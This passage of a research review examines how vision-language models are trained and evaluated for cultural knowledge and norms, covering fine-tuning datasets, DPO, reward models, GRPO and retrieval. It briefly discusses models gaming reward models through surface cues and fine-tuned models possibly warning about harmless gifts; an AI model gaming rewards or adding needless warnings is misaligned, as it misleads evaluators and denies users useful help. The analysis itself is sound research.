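| MERLIN, naming people and things in news photos | 66.0 | 81.1 |
| XM100, captions in 36 languages | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| M3Exam, school exam questions | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| MaXM, general questions about images | 53.3 | 53.9 |
| Average | 55.3 | 60.3 |

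The two largest gains have explanations that involve little cultural knowledge. In MERLIN, the model has to give the English Wikipedia title of something mentioned in a news article. The training mix included about 90,000 additional examples of almost exactly this task, in English and the test's five languages. Under a scoring rule that also accepts other names and longer answers, the gain shrinks from 15.1 points to 7.6, so about half of it came from giving the title in the expected form.

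In the caption test, Pangea scored zero in Telugu, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese, although it could write captions in many similar languages. It probably wrote in the wrong language or failed to write a caption. CulturalPangea scored between 27.6 and 84.1 in these four languages, and these improvements account for more than three-quarters of its average gain over Pangea.

On CVQA, MaRVL and ALM-Bench, the tests most concerned with culture, the average gain was 2.5 points. CVQA accuracy rose from 66.0% to 74.1% for Singapore but fell from 61.9% to 56.3% for Mexico and from 46.5% to 43.5% for questions in Igbo. Llama 3.2 11B, a somewhat larger model without this training, scored 69.6% on CVQA but did much worse than CulturalPangea on MaRVL and ALM-Bench.

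The subjects that improved most also reflect what Wikidata contains. On ALM-Bench, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 71.8% on heritage and by about a tenth on food and media. It rose by less than 1% on festivals and about 2% on religion. Wikidata can supply a temple's name and location, but it has much less about what people do there.

### Do the gains reach cultures left out of training?

Liu and colleagues tested this by training LLaVA-1.5 7B on one continent at a time. The table shows recognition accuracy on every continent:

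| Trained on | Africa | Asia | Europe | Americas | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 85.8% | 72.7% | 70.5% | 71.4% | 69.7% |
| Asia | 75.8% | 88.6% | 75.0% | 75.8% | 75.3% |
| Europe | 77.6% | 75.6% | 86.9% | 75.6% | 76.1% |
| Americas | 75.4% | 73.2% | 72.5% | 86.0% | 76.1% |
| Oceania | 64.1% | 63.1% | 63.6% | 65.3% | 84.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 51.2% overall. Training on African concepts alone brought accuracy on the other continents to about 70–73%, and training on concepts from the continent being tested added another 14 to 16 points.

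Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to connections between cultures. Some connections surely exist, for instance between mosques in Africa and in Asia, but pictures of African dishes and landmarks seem unlikely to teach a model to identify Peking opera. Much of the first gain more likely comes from practice with GPT-4o's multiple-choice questions, and the further 14 to 16 points are a better estimate of what the model learned about particular concepts. A control model trained on the same kind of questions about cars or garden tools would help settle this.

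CulturalPangea improved by 3.3 points on 17 ALM-Bench languages that CulturalGround doesn't include, nearly as much as on the whole test. The gains ranged from 11.1 points in Scots Gaelic to 0.4 in Filipino. Nyandwi and colleagues think the model improved on these languages because most things appear in the training data in several languages, so it links the knowledge to the thing itself. This is a good sign for small languages, but CulturalGround can still cover a culture without including its language. Assamese, Gujarati and Bhojpuri are among the 17, for example, and CulturalGround has plenty of examples about India.

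### What happens to general ability?

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can weaken a model's existing skills. It made the text-only model of Sahu and colleagues worse at mathematics. The vision-language models declined less. Liu and colleagues tested three of their models on school science questions and on reading text in images, and no score fell by more than 0.9 points. CulturalPangea's scores on general tests dropped by 2–3% early in training, then rose above their starting level. Its developers credit the ordinary examples they mixed in, which continued to train the model's older skills.

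The recovery was incomplete, though. CulturalPangea's score on exam questions in English fell from 61.4% to 58.0%. In the other languages it rose by 4.7 points on average, but Vietnamese accounts for half of that rise. The tests also leave out some chatbot uses, such as long conversations and writing code.

### Teaching norms with NormViz

The examples so far mostly teach a model to name things and recall facts about them, whereas the NormViz test is about norms. To build it, Yerukola and colleagues searched country-specific collections of web images for suitable photographs, but these make up only 7.2% of the final pairs. Image generators produced the rest, either from scratch or by editing one detail of a generated picture.

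The norms in the test come from three earlier text-only datasets, which people had already checked. GPT-4o removed norms that a picture can't show, such as the advice to remain humble. For each remaining norm, it described one scene in which someone follows or breaks the norm and another in which the same object has no special meaning. For example, standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice is offensive in some countries, but using them to reach for food has no special meaning.

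Testing models on pairs of pictures with different labels exposes those that give the same answer to everything. PaliGemma 2 called every picture culturally significant, so it got no pairs right, but it would have been right 39% of the time if the pictures had been scored individually.

*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* doesn't use such pairs. Small recent models scored up to 93.88% on its multiple-choice questions about the feelings, beliefs and intentions of people in culturally varied photographs. According to the paper, the models may have preferred the most positive description, whatever the picture showed. On NormViz, guessing would get one in nine pairs right. Most models barely exceed that, and some don't reach it. GPT-5.2 got 22.7% and Gemini 3 Flash got 25.3%. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

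GPT-5.2 rarely identified offensive behaviour in pictures, with an F1 score of 17.9. (F1 combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct.) When written descriptions replaced the pictures, its score rose to 56.5. The model had evidently learned many of the norms but didn't apply them to the pictures. Even with descriptions, it failed on more than half of the pairs.

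For training, Yerukola and colleagues built a separate set:

1. They took norms from CANDLE, a large collection of statements about cultures that other researchers had extracted from web pages.
2. GPT-4o compared these with the test norms for the same country and removed any that matched. An author checked 50 of its decisions and found no missed match.
3. Stable Diffusion 3 drew 100 pictures of each norm and 100 of its neutral counterpart.
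4. A scoring model measured how well each picture fits its own description and that of its counterpart.
5. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of what each remaining picture shows and why it is or isn't appropriate.

The fourth step removes pairs in which the generator failed to draw the difference. If $s(I, P)$ is the fit between picture $I$ and description $P$, and $n$ and $b$ stand for the norm and its neutral counterpart, each pair gets the score

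$$d = s(I_n, P_n) + s(I_b, P_b) - s(I_b, P_n) - s(I_n, P_b)$$

Suppose each picture scores 0.9 against its own description and 0.3 against the other's. Then $d$ is 1.2, and the pair passes the threshold of 0.8. If the generator drew the chopsticks beside the bowl in both pictures, the two pictures would fit each description about equally well, and $d$ would be close to zero.

About 64,000 pictures made up the final training set. Yerukola and colleagues used them to fine-tune two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba:

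| | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both pictures right | 14.9% | 27.7% | 19.6% | 26.7% |
| F1, significant behaviour | 59.7 | 60.5 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| F1, offensive behaviour | 12.1 | 29.8 | 19.3 | 35.0 |
| F1, neutral behaviour | 41.3 | 62.6 | 50.5 | 57.1 |
| F1, generated pictures | 37.3 | 52.5 | 43.5 | 53.5 |
| F1, real photographs | 28.2 | 36.4 | 32.6 | 35.9 |

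After fine-tuning, both small models did slightly better than Gemini 3 Flash. The 4B model improved most in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, by 15 to 25 points, and got worse only in Argentina, by 11.5 points. The gains were larger on generated images than on real photographs, particularly for the 8B model, so some of what the models learned may apply mainly to generated images. The training norms come from the same 16 countries as the test, so the experiment shows transfer to new norms but doesn't test transfer to new countries. Yerukola and colleagues report no tests of general ability.

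### Did the models learn the norms?

A further experiment casts doubt on this. Yerukola and colleagues tested whether overlap between training and test data could explain the gains by building another training set from the test norms themselves. This should have given the models a large advantage, but the 4B model scored only 23.9%, compared with 23.2% after training on a set of the same size built from other norms, and the 8B model scored 26.7%, compared with 24.5%.

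Yerukola and colleagues conclude that missing information about norms isn't what limits this kind of fine-tuning. This fits poorly with their main conclusion from the description test, that reasoning about norms is the hardest barrier. If the models mainly lacked knowledge of the norms, teaching them those exact norms should have helped far more.

One possible explanation is that the training mostly changed how the models use the three labels. PaliGemma 2 always answered "significant", which gives an F1 score of 56.3 for that label, and the untrained 4B model scored only slightly higher, at 59.7. After training, the 4B model called pictures neutral or offensive much more often, which would raise its score whichever norms it was trained on.

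The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may also have been too low for the model to learn many new facts. It was $2 \times 10^{-7}$, while Nyandwi and colleagues used a rate 25 times as large, and Liu and colleagues used one 100 times as large for LLaVA. The comparison is rough because the number of steps also matters, but repeating the experiment with a higher rate would be easy.

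A third problem is that the 8B model has considerable knowledge of norms that it can't apply to images, even after fine-tuning. It got 40.2% of pairs right from descriptions alone without any cultural fine-tuning, but only 26.7% from the pictures after fine-tuning. Adding more norms to the training data won't necessarily fix this. Yerukola and colleagues suggest marking the relevant part of each picture or adding a contrastive loss for cultural content.

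### Can synthetic data teach more than their generators know?

Most of these examples come from other models, whose mistakes can end up in the training data. If GPT-4o can't identify a gift as offensive in Kenya, it can't write a correct question about that gift, and a model trained on its questions will learn its mistakes.

Sometimes, however, the fine-tuned model outperforms the model that generated its data. LLaVA-1.5 7B recognised 88.0% of the concepts in CultureVerse after fine-tuning, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o, which had written the questions. This is possible because GPT-4o was given the answers and didn't have to recognise the concepts in the pictures. The names of the concepts came from Wikipedia, and the pictures came from image searches for those names.

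The same model only matched GPT-4o on cultural knowledge and scenes, where the question writer has to supply more of the content. This would be expected if the generator's knowledge sets a limit, but it is weak evidence because the scores are so high that there is little room for improvement.

NormViz shows the same effect more strongly. GPT-4o gets 16.3% of the test pairs right, and a 4B model trained on its explanations gets 27.7%. Yerukola and colleagues can point out that GPT-4o didn't have to know the norms it explained, because they came from CANDLE. Nyandwi and colleagues can similarly point out that their facts come from Wikidata and the language models mainly improve the wording.

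An outside source has flaws of its own, however. Wikidata has more entries and pictures for richer countries such as Japan. CANDLE contains what people wrote about cultures on the web, which may include outdated customs and travellers' impressions. Nyandwi and colleagues also let the language models that generated answers add brief cultural background of their own. They told the filtering model to keep uncertain cases, because it might lack knowledge of obscure things. This keeps rare cultural content but also lets through mistakes about the subjects on which models are least reliable.

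Image generators are a greater risk because they have no database showing what a ritual looks like. Experts had already found faults in CulTwin's generated pictures of art and architecture. For NormViz, people from each country validated the test images, but nobody checked the training images. Yerukola and colleagues accept that the training images may contain inconsistencies, but argue that noisy data can still help in large quantities.

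The human checks on the test give a rough idea of how noisy the training data might be. Each pair was meant to have one neutral picture, but in 14.6% of the pairs that made it into the test, annotators from the relevant country found that one picture showed appropriate behaviour and the other offensive behaviour. The training set uses the same approach with a different image generator, and mislabelled pictures there keep their wrong labels.

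## Can culturally appropriate answers be rewarded directly?

Preference tuning can favour an answer because it suits the culture, whereas supervised fine-tuning rewards one particular wording. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) uses preference tuning on text-only models, arguing that a model has to prioritise suitable answers as well as know about cultural differences.

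### From a judgement to a loss

In one example from CROSS, Qiu and colleagues' test of cultural safety, a user needs a housewarming gift for a colleague in Iran who likes things made of glass. The user uploads a photo of wine glasses and asks where to buy them. Alcohol is illegal in Iran, so the glasses would be a bad choice. Suppose a model could give two answers, one that explains the problem and suggests a vase, and one that lists shops that sell wine glasses.

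An annotator marks the warning as the better answer, $y^+$, and the shop list as the worse one, $y^-$. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns this mark into a loss. For a question $x$ and an image $v$, *HII-DPO* (2026) gives it as

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x,v)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+|x,v)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x,v)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-|x,v)}\right)$$

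Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a whole answer, and $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the copy.

At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the warning by 5 and lowers that of the shop list by 15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Qiu and colleagues used, the bracket equals 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss would be the same if the warning had dropped by 5 and the shop list by 25, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. DPO can therefore teach a model to avoid the bad answer without making the good one more likely.

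The cultural content is in which answer the developer labels as better. For a housewarming in France, the shop list would probably be better and the warning would be absurd, so the developer would swap the two labels and keep the same formula. Preference tuning of this kind is therefore an explicit cultural objective.

### What CROSS measures

The researchers, from UCLA, Salesforce and Google DeepMind, took norms that people had already checked for two text-only datasets. For each norm, they chose an object, found a photo of it and reworded the question so that it can't be answered without the photo. This produced 321 questions about shopping, meals and outdoor activities in 16 countries. GPT-4o wrote two more English versions of each question, set in different situations, and translated the originals into local languages, which brought the total to 1,284.

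Each answer gets 0 or 1 on four criteria. Awareness means recognising the norm, and education means explaining its meaning or origin. Compliance means not recommending anything that breaks the norm. Helpfulness means giving practical advice that suits the situation. These are the results for some of the 21 models on the English questions in the easier part of the test:

| Model | Awareness | Education | Compliance | Helpfulness |
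|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 61.79% | 37.73% | 60.58% | 61.19% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.65% | 19.32% | 46.50% | 43.84% |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 30.07% | 7.13% | 27.54% | 27.66% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27.05% | 2.90% | 28.01% | 25.60% |
| GPT-4o | 20.29% | 2.05% | 25.60% | 21.74% |

The abstract gives Gemini-2.5-Pro's compliance as 37.73%, but in the results table this is its score for education. Its awareness score fell to 50.36% when the questions were in local languages. Letting o1 reason for longer made little difference. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

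### Two remedies

Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary multiple-choice questions from CVQA. Questions about the 16 countries in CROSS improved most of its scores, while questions about other countries hardly helped. They then had GPT-4o turn CVQA questions into training data about behaviour:

1. GPT-4o identified a norm implied by a question and its image.
2. It imagined a situation in which someone unknowingly breaks the norm, and added a question that sounds harmless.
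3. It checked whether the result was plausible and raised a serious cultural problem.
4. It wrote a good answer, with instructions to show awareness, give context, respect the norm and be helpful.
5. For DPO, it also wrote an answer that lacked one or more of these qualities.

This gave 1,094 examples from the countries in CROSS and 1,152 from other countries. The researchers used the good answers for supervised fine-tuning and the pairs for DPO.

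Supervised fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's awareness from 20.29% to 80.43% and its compliance from 25.60% to 80.80%. With DPO, awareness reached 46.17% and compliance 46.79%. (The paper's introduction credits the higher figures to both methods together, but they must come from supervised fine-tuning, because Qiu and colleagues put DPO's gains at 3 to 28 points.)

Both methods cost some general ability. Before this training, GPT-4o scored 68.88% on MMMU, a test with images from many academic subjects, and 83.09% on MME, a broader test of image understanding. Afterwards, it scored:

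| Training examples | MMMU, fine-tuning | MMMU, DPO | MME, fine-tuning | MME, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in CROSS | 63.33% | 67.78% | 81.10% | 81.64% |
| Other countries | 66.67% | 66.67% | 79.80% | 79.97% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that DPO largely preserves general ability while supervised fine-tuning doesn't. The first row supports this, but in the second row the two methods reduce general ability by almost the same amount.

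Fine-tuning also involved more training than DPO. It made about 1,100 updates, one after every example, while DPO made about 140, one after every eight. Fine-tuning also used a higher learning rate. A longer run of DPO might have produced larger gains and larger drawbacks.

### Which faults are worth showing?

The researchers also trained GPT-4o on each kind of flawed answer separately. These are the results on the easier part of CROSS, and on MMMU:

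| What is wrong with the worse answer | Awareness | Education | Compliance | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 20.29% | 2.05% | 25.60% | 68.88% |
| Breaks the norm, no help, no explanation | 39.37% | 2.54% | 42.27% | 63.33% |
| Breaks the norm, no help | 51.33% | 5.56% | 58.45% | 62.00% |
| No help | 42.51% | 3.86% | 44.57% | 62.00% |
| No explanation | 26.57% | 2.29% | 33.45% | 64.00% |
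| Mixture of all four | 46.17% | 5.19% | 46.79% | 67.78% |

Qiu and colleagues recommend the mixture and write that it gives the best cultural gains. In their table, though, answers that explain the norm and then break it did better on all three cultural measures shown here. The mixture's advantage is that it kept more general ability.

An answer that explains a cultural norm but then gives advice that doesn't take it into account makes a good hard negative. It shares the better answer's subject and much of its content, so the loss can fall only if the model learns to prefer the better advice.

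The answers in the fifth row were supposed to lack only an explanation, so training against them should have taught GPT-4o to explain norms, but its education score rose by just 0.24 points. Its cultural awareness rose even though the prompts for all four kinds of flawed answer asked for that quality. Perhaps GPT-4o didn't follow the prompts closely when it wrote the answers. In any case, a developer can't yet count on improving one quality by removing it from the worse answer.

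### GPT-4o in every role

GPT-4o wrote the training questions and answers, checked them, learned from them and graded the results. It also wrote two-thirds of the English test questions. The prompt for writing good answers listed the four qualities that the judge scored. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to write answers in the form that GPT-4o rewards.

Style can't be the whole explanation, because the same data hardly helped two small open models. Supervised fine-tuning raised the awareness score of InternVL2.5-4B from 6.88% to 7.85% and that of InternVL2.5-8B from 4.13% to 7.49%. If the judge were mainly rewarding a style, these models should have been able to learn it too. Qiu and colleagues attribute the small gains to a lack of cultural knowledge. The two models scored 59% and 60% on CVQA, compared with 88% for GPT-4o.

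GPT-4o probably knew many of the norms already and learned to bring them up without being asked. This would also explain why training examples from other countries helped so much, with gains in the same range of 37 to 60 points. A model can apply a general habit of looking for cultural problems to a new country, but it can't infer Iranian law from Indonesian customs.

The trained model could also warn people about perfectly good gifts. CROSS can't measure how often this happens, because every question in it contains a hidden problem. A simple check would be to ask about the same wine glasses for a party in France.

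Qiu and colleagues also trained without images because the rewritten questions were only weakly connected to the photos. They call this a limitation, since text-only training may not teach a model to notice the important details in a picture.

*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes alternative versions of DPO that keep the answer fixed and vary the image. For example, the same warning about alcohol would be right for a photo of wine glasses but wrong for a photo of vases.

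### How good is the judge?

The prompt for the judge, GPT-4o, states the norm, so the judge's task is easier than the model's. GPT-4o can therefore grade an answer about a custom it would otherwise have missed.

Qiu and colleagues compared its scores with expert ratings for 100 answers, half from GPT-4o and half from Gemini-2.5-Pro. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement:

| Answers from | Awareness | Education | Compliance | Helpfulness |
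|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

These numbers are high, but some are based on very few cases. GPT-4o explained the norm in only about 2% of its answers, which would be one answer in a sample of 50. If the judge found one good explanation and the expert found that one and one more, the correlation would be 0.70.

The check also covered only the original GPT-4o. A bias would matter most for the fine-tuned versions, because they write longer warnings of the kind the judge checks for. Ratings from people in the 16 countries who didn't know which model wrote each answer would be much stronger evidence.

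The published disagreements suggest that the judge is sometimes too lenient. In one, a user wanted a temporary tattoo for a party in Thailand and uploaded a photo of a *Sak Yant*, a sacred design. GPT-4o declined to identify the tattoo and suggested looking for custom designs on Etsy or Amazon. The judge gave GPT-4o credit for compliance because it hadn't directly recommended the sacred design. The human rater disagreed because the model had missed the tattoo's significance altogether.

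### Why facts are easier to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and is rewarded for the good ones. For questions with one right answer, a short program can set the reward. *HopChain* (2026) gives the usual rule for vision-language models: the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise.

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As *Visual-RFT++* (2026) explains, it has the model write several answers to the same question and compares them with each other. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

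$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a model gives four answers when asked which instrument accompanies Peking opera, and two of them are *jinghu*, which is correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The correct answers get an advantage of 1 and become more likely, while the others get −1 and become less likely. If all four answers are wrong, they all get an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Like preference tuning, this method works best when the model already has some of the knowledge.

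No such program can grade the advice about wine glasses. A program that searched for the word "alcohol" would also reward an answer that recommends the glasses for serving alcohol. Good answers can mention the law, the colleague's religion or a safer gift, but a reference answer covers only one of these.

A developer could instead ask the model whether the gift is acceptable in Iran and check its answer against Yerukola and colleagues' labels. But that question already prompts the model to look for a norm, whereas a user who asks only for shops gives no such hint.

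Checkable rewards work in many languages. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on text-only reasoning puzzles in 11 languages, and most of the improvement carried over between languages. Training in Spanish improved French results by only one point less than training in French did. This transfer is useful for puzzles, whose answers are the same everywhere, but on cultural questions it could bring Spanish customs into French answers.

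### Training a model to give the reward

Where a program can't set the reward, a second model can. A reward model gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. Training usually assumes that people prefer one answer to another with a probability that depends on the difference in scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

Searches found no 2026 work that trains vision-language models on cultural questions by reinforcement learning, though some may exist. For text-only models, *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) built a reward model for cultural appropriateness and used it for reinforcement learning with GRPO. It turned about 1,600 norms into 4,192 everyday situations from 19 cultures, without stating the norm in the situation. Various language models responded to the situations, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given the norm, scored their answers.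 The reward model learned from pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers.

Their results for Qwen3-4B show why a reward model for general quality isn't enough. NormCompass is their own test, scored from 1 to 5, and CultureForest is a separate one:

| Reward during training | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 56.18 |
| General reward model | 3.52 | 23.96 |
| Cultural reward model | 3.69 | 57.60 |
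| Cultural reward plus a reward for using the norm | 3.86 | 60.28 |

General reward models tend to favour politeness. In one example, someone receives a gift at a workplace farewell in Germany, where the custom is to open gifts straight away. The general models preferred an answer that advised thanking everyone and opening it later in private, while the cultural reward model preferred one that followed the custom.

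The reward in the last row comes from another model, which estimates whether the answer and its reasoning are based on the relevant norm. It improved Qwen3-4B's results on both tests. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the cultural reward left the CultureForest score unchanged, and adding the second reward lowered it by 1.3 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute this drop mostly to badly formatted answers.

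The gains on NormCompass have the same weakness as those in CROSS, because GPT-5.6 Sol both supplied the preferences and graded the test. It agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other (0.73 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A better judge would not remove the disagreement among the human raters.

Reward models can also score well for the wrong reasons. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested whether reward models could pick the one suitable answer out of four for ten cultures. The best model was right 76.5% of the time. Questions about values were the hardest, and most models relied heavily on surface features such as the language or an explicit mention of the culture. A model trained with such a reward could learn to add "in Japanese culture" to its answers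 without improving the advice.

Zhang and colleagues partly got around the lack of checkable answers by using reinforcement learning on the judge. A program can check whether the judge chose the answer that the dataset marks as better, even though it can't check whether advice is appropriate. The judge also had to write down culturally specific criteria before giving its verdict. This training made it rely less on surface features. The same approach might work with images if someone has labelled the better answers correctly.

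### Whose preferences count?

The most direct way to get such labels is to ask people from the culture. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) had native speakers rate about 31,700 answers to 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, then used DPO with the best- and worst-rated answers to each question.

On a 10-point scale, this raised Gemma2-9B from 6.49 to 6.90 on Chinese questions and from 5.33 to 5.85 on Arab ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers reached only 6.44 and 5.46, whereas in CROSS it was the better of the two methods. One reason may be that people wrote many of the reference answers in CARE, while GPT-4o wrote those in CROSS to match the judge's criteria. Mistral-7B, a weak model, gained little, as InternVL did in CROSS. It rose from 3.53 to 3.61 on Chinese questions.

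Native speakers seem well suited to judging norms. In CARE, they could confidently answer 87% to 100% of the questions about social norms without looking anything up, but only 17% of the questions about particular Japanese people, places and things. Their ratings also agreed closely with those of additional annotators. But only two people provided the main ratings for Chinese culture, and two for the whole Arab world. High agreement within such small groups doesn't show what a farmer in Yemen or a teenager in Casablanca would prefer.

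When people do disagree, DPO exaggerates the majority view. Suppose 70% of the annotators in a country prefer answer A and 30% prefer B. The loss is lowest when the bracket in the DPO formula equals $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. With $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{8.5}$, nearly 5,000. A model that started out undecided would then almost never answer B. The next-word loss would reproduce the 70–30 split.

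Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, looked at disagreement between countries. They trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and Israel, starting from a global one. Their method drops most comparisons on which the country's annotators and the global model agree, then gives each remaining comparison the weight

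$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_{glo}(y^+) - r_{glo}(y^-))/b},\ 1\right)$$

Here $r_{glo}$ is the global model's score, $y^+$ is the answer the local annotator preferred, and $b$ sets how fast the weight falls. With $b = 1$, a comparison gets a weight of 0.37 if the global model scores $y^+$ one point lower than the other answer, and 0.05 if the gap is three points. Oh and colleagues argue that sharp disagreements are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views.

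On average, the method predicted 63.4% of a country's preferences correctly, compared with 62.1% after training on all the country's data. But it predicted only 28.7% of the preferences distinctive to the country correctly. Oh and colleagues regard this as a reasonable balance and warn that a high score on distinctive preferences could indicate a biased model.

For questions of etiquette, their weighting seems risky. If a global reward model strongly prefers the helpful list of shops, an Iranian annotator's preference for the warning gets almost no weight, even though local knowledge matters here. The version of DPO that gives more weight to the worst-served groups would tend to amplify such preferences, but it would also amplify genuine mistakes. A developer can't choose between the two methods from the size of the disagreement alone, so somebody has to find out why the annotators disagree.

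Sometimes the best answer leaves the choice open. Another question in CROSS is about giving wine glasses to a colleague in India for Diwali. Gemini-2.5-Pro replied that they could be fine if the user is certain the colleague drinks wine, and suggested vases or candle holders otherwise. This seems like good advice in a country where some people drink and others don't. The judge gave the answer credit for awareness and compliance but none for helpfulness, and the human rater agreed. A model trained on that score would learn to treat all Indian colleagues as if they shared one view of alcohol.

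## Can cultural knowledge be supplied when the model is used, not trained?

Fine-tuning and preference tuning require a developer to decide in advance what a model should learn. The developer could instead leave the model unchanged and give it the relevant facts with each question. If that worked well, supplying cultural knowledge would require neither diverse training data nor a cultural objective.

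### Looking up an article

Retrieval-augmented generation automates this. A search program finds a document that fits the question, and the model reads it before answering. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *RAVENEA*, tested the method on 1,868 images from eight countries, including Nigeria, Mexico and Korea. They attached Wikipedia articles to each image in two stages:

1. GPT-4o wrote a caption, and a keyword search with that caption picked ten of more than six million English articles.
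2. Annotators judged whether each article concerned the same country as the image, whether it concerned the same kind of subject, and whether the image or caption showed its topic. They could also add an article that the search had missed.

The search missed relevant articles most often for Mexico (25.6%) and Korea (19.6%).

The researchers then trained CLIP to rank the articles for a given image. One term of the loss compares a relevant article, with similarity $s^+$ to the image, and an irrelevant one, with similarity $s^-$:

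$$L_{rank} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - (s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

With a margin $\delta$ of 0.2 and similarities of 0.30 for the relevant article and 0.25 for the irrelevant one, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero once the relevant article's similarity is higher by at least 0.2. After training, CLIP ranked a relevant article first for 72.05% of images, up from 60.87%. This is an explicit cultural objective because the relevance labels are cultural judgements, but it trains only the search tool, not the model that answers.

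During the test, the model gets the first 256 words of the top article and an instruction to use the culture that the article and the image share. Longer extracts rarely helped. These are accuracies on four-option questions from CVQA:

| Model | No article | Article chosen by original CLIP | Article chosen by trained CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.8% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 42.6% | 67.0% | 69.4% |
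| InternVL3-8B | 71.3% | 78.5% | 81.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.6% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 62.7% | 44.5% | 50.2% |
| Average of 17 models | 67.1% | 71.9% | 73.3% |

The average gain of 6.2 points overstates the typical gain. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from three models (the first two in the table and Qwen2.5-VL-7B), and the median gain is 2.9 points. The cultural training of the search tool accounts for only 1.4 of the 6.2 points. The scores are consistent with a test of about 209 questions, so 1.4 points would be about three questions per model.

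The content of the articles does matter, though. Li and colleagues gave twelve of the models either Wikipedia articles about unrelated countries or strings of random letters. Average accuracy fell from 66.0% to 60.6% with the unrelated articles and to 62.3% with the random letters, so the gains don't come simply from a longer prompt.

On a second task, writing a one-sentence caption, the average score rose from 57.5% to 68.8%. But the score depends only on whether the caption names the right country or uses its adjective, so "A Mexican street" gets full marks for any street in Mexico. A model can often copy the country's name from the article. Li and colleagues defend the measure because it agreed with human preferences better than four standard metrics did, but they tested this on only ten images.

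### Why larger models gain less

*M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a much larger test, which used more than 80,000 questions, most of them about food, and gave eleven open models five passages each. Retrieving passages by image and question helped the small models, but the gain shrank as models grew, until they did as well or better without retrieval.

To find out why, the researchers had another model rate how relevant the passages were. With highly relevant passages, models kept 95–100% of the answers they had already got right and corrected 80–90% of the wrong ones. With irrelevant passages, they kept only 40–60% of their right answers.

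Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right on its own. If good passages preserve 97% of its right answers and correct 85% of the others, it ends up with about 94. If bad passages preserve only half of its right answers, it loses about 37 of them. A weaker model that starts with 40 right answers has fewer right answers to lose and more wrong ones to correct. The largest models also tended to keep their original answers, which protected them from bad passages but made them less responsive to good ones.

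Real searches would probably do worse, because Anugraha and colleagues built their collection of articles partly by searching Wikipedia for the correct answers. This made the collection more likely than usual to contain the relevant information.

### Can a model apply a description it has just read?

Finding the right article doesn't help if the model can't connect it with the picture. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *CROPE*, tested this ability with 1,060 yes/no questions, such as whether there is injera (an Ethiopian flatbread) in a picture that actually shows ugali, an East African porridge. (This is the test that CultureCLIP's developers adapted.)

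The researchers asked each question in up to four ways. With only the picture and the question, a model has to rely on what it learned in training. In the other versions, it also gets a Wikipedia summary of the concept in the question, an example picture with a caption, or both. The change in score shows how well it uses what it has been given. These are F1 scores for some of the open models:

| Model | Nothing added | Summary | Example picture | Both |
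|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGen-MM | 69.2 | 52.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 74.1 | 64.7 | 77.3 | 75.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 64.7 | 57.8 | 66.9 | 71.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 74.4 | 67.1 | 49.5 | 72.4 |
| Idefics2 | 70.6 | 53.7 | 44.1 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 79.1 | 53.2 | – | – |

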